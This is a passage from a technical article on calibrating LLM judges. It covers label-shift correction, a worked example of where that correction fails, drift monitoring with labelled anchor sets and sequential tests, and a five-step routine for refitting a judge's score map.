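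The correction doesn't fix a map that was already wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that any error in the log-odds stays the same size after the correction.

The new base rate can be estimated without labels. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) recommends an earlier algorithm by Saerens and colleagues, provided the probabilities are calibrated first. The algorithm averages the calibrated probabilities of the new cases, uses that average as the new base rate, corrects the probabilities to match, and repeats until the estimate stops changing.

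Suppose a judge gives a high score to 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and a low score to the rest. At a base rate of 0.5, the probability that an answer is correct is 0.8 if it gets a high score and 0.2 if it gets a low one. If 26% of new answers get a high score, the average probability is 0.26 × 0.8 + 0.74 × 0.2 = 0.356. Recomputing the probabilities with 0.356 as the base rate gives an average of 0.269, and the estimates eventually settle at 0.1.

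Harder questions can make both the correction and the estimate wrong. Suppose the base rate falls to 0.1, but the wrong answers are also more convincing, so that 40% of them get a high score. Then 44% of all answers get a high score, and the algorithm estimates a base rate of 0.4. The corrected probability for a high score is 0.73, while the true one is 0.18. A few dozen labels would reveal an error this large.

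For comparisons between two answers in random order, the base rate for "the first answer is better" is always 0.5, so this correction isn't needed.

### A routine for monitoring and refitting

Monitoring needs two labelled sets because the judge and the cases can change separately. One is a fixed set of old answers, often called anchors, so any shift in its scores must come from the judge. The other is a fresh sample of current answers, which also shows changes in the cases.

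Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, tested how many anchors are enough. (This is not the Li who wrote *Calibrate, Don't Curate*.) With 200 anchors, and one rescored for every five incoming answers, the monitor detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs on chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 anchors, and one rescored for every 20 incoming answers, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each.

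Repeating an ordinary significance test causes false alarms because each check is another chance to cross the threshold. On chatbot answers, this raised an alarm in 75% of the streams in which nothing had changed. Yitao Li instead used a running total that starts at 1 and grows when bets that something has changed win. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair, and the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. With ten such totals, one for each direction of change in each of five grading criteria, the false-alarm rate was about 3%, below the 10% limit.

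This monitor tracks the average gap between the judge and the human labels, so it could miss a change like Gemma's, where stricter grades for weak proposals largely cancelled out more lenient grades for strong ones. The log-loss on the anchors is therefore worth checking too.

A reasonable routine has five steps:

1. **Record the conditions.** Store the judge's version, prompt and settings with a, b, c and the base rate of the calibration set. Keep about 200 labelled anchors that played no part in the fit.
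2. **Rescore the anchors after any change to the judge.** *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) includes changes of provider, numerical precision and decoding settings. If more than half the scores now have the same value, Zhang and Yang advise against using the new version. Otherwise, have it score the old calibration set and refit the map.
3. **Label a random sample of current answers regularly.** Compare the average forecast with the share that are correct, and the log-loss with that of a constant forecast. With 200 labels and a true share of 30%, the observed share has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so small gaps mean little.
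4. **Make the smallest repair that works.** If the average forecast is off but the AUROC is about the same, change only c. If the errors differ between low and high scores, refit a, b and c on about 150 current labels or more.
5. **Test before switching.** Compare the old and new maps on labels that neither has used, and keep the old one available.

*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar schedule at one company, where people relabel about 300 explanations each week and an alarm goes off if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average human rater. The sample deliberately includes more of the newer items, where changes are most likely. This helps catch problems early, but the sample's share of positives has to be reweighted before it can serve as the new base rate.
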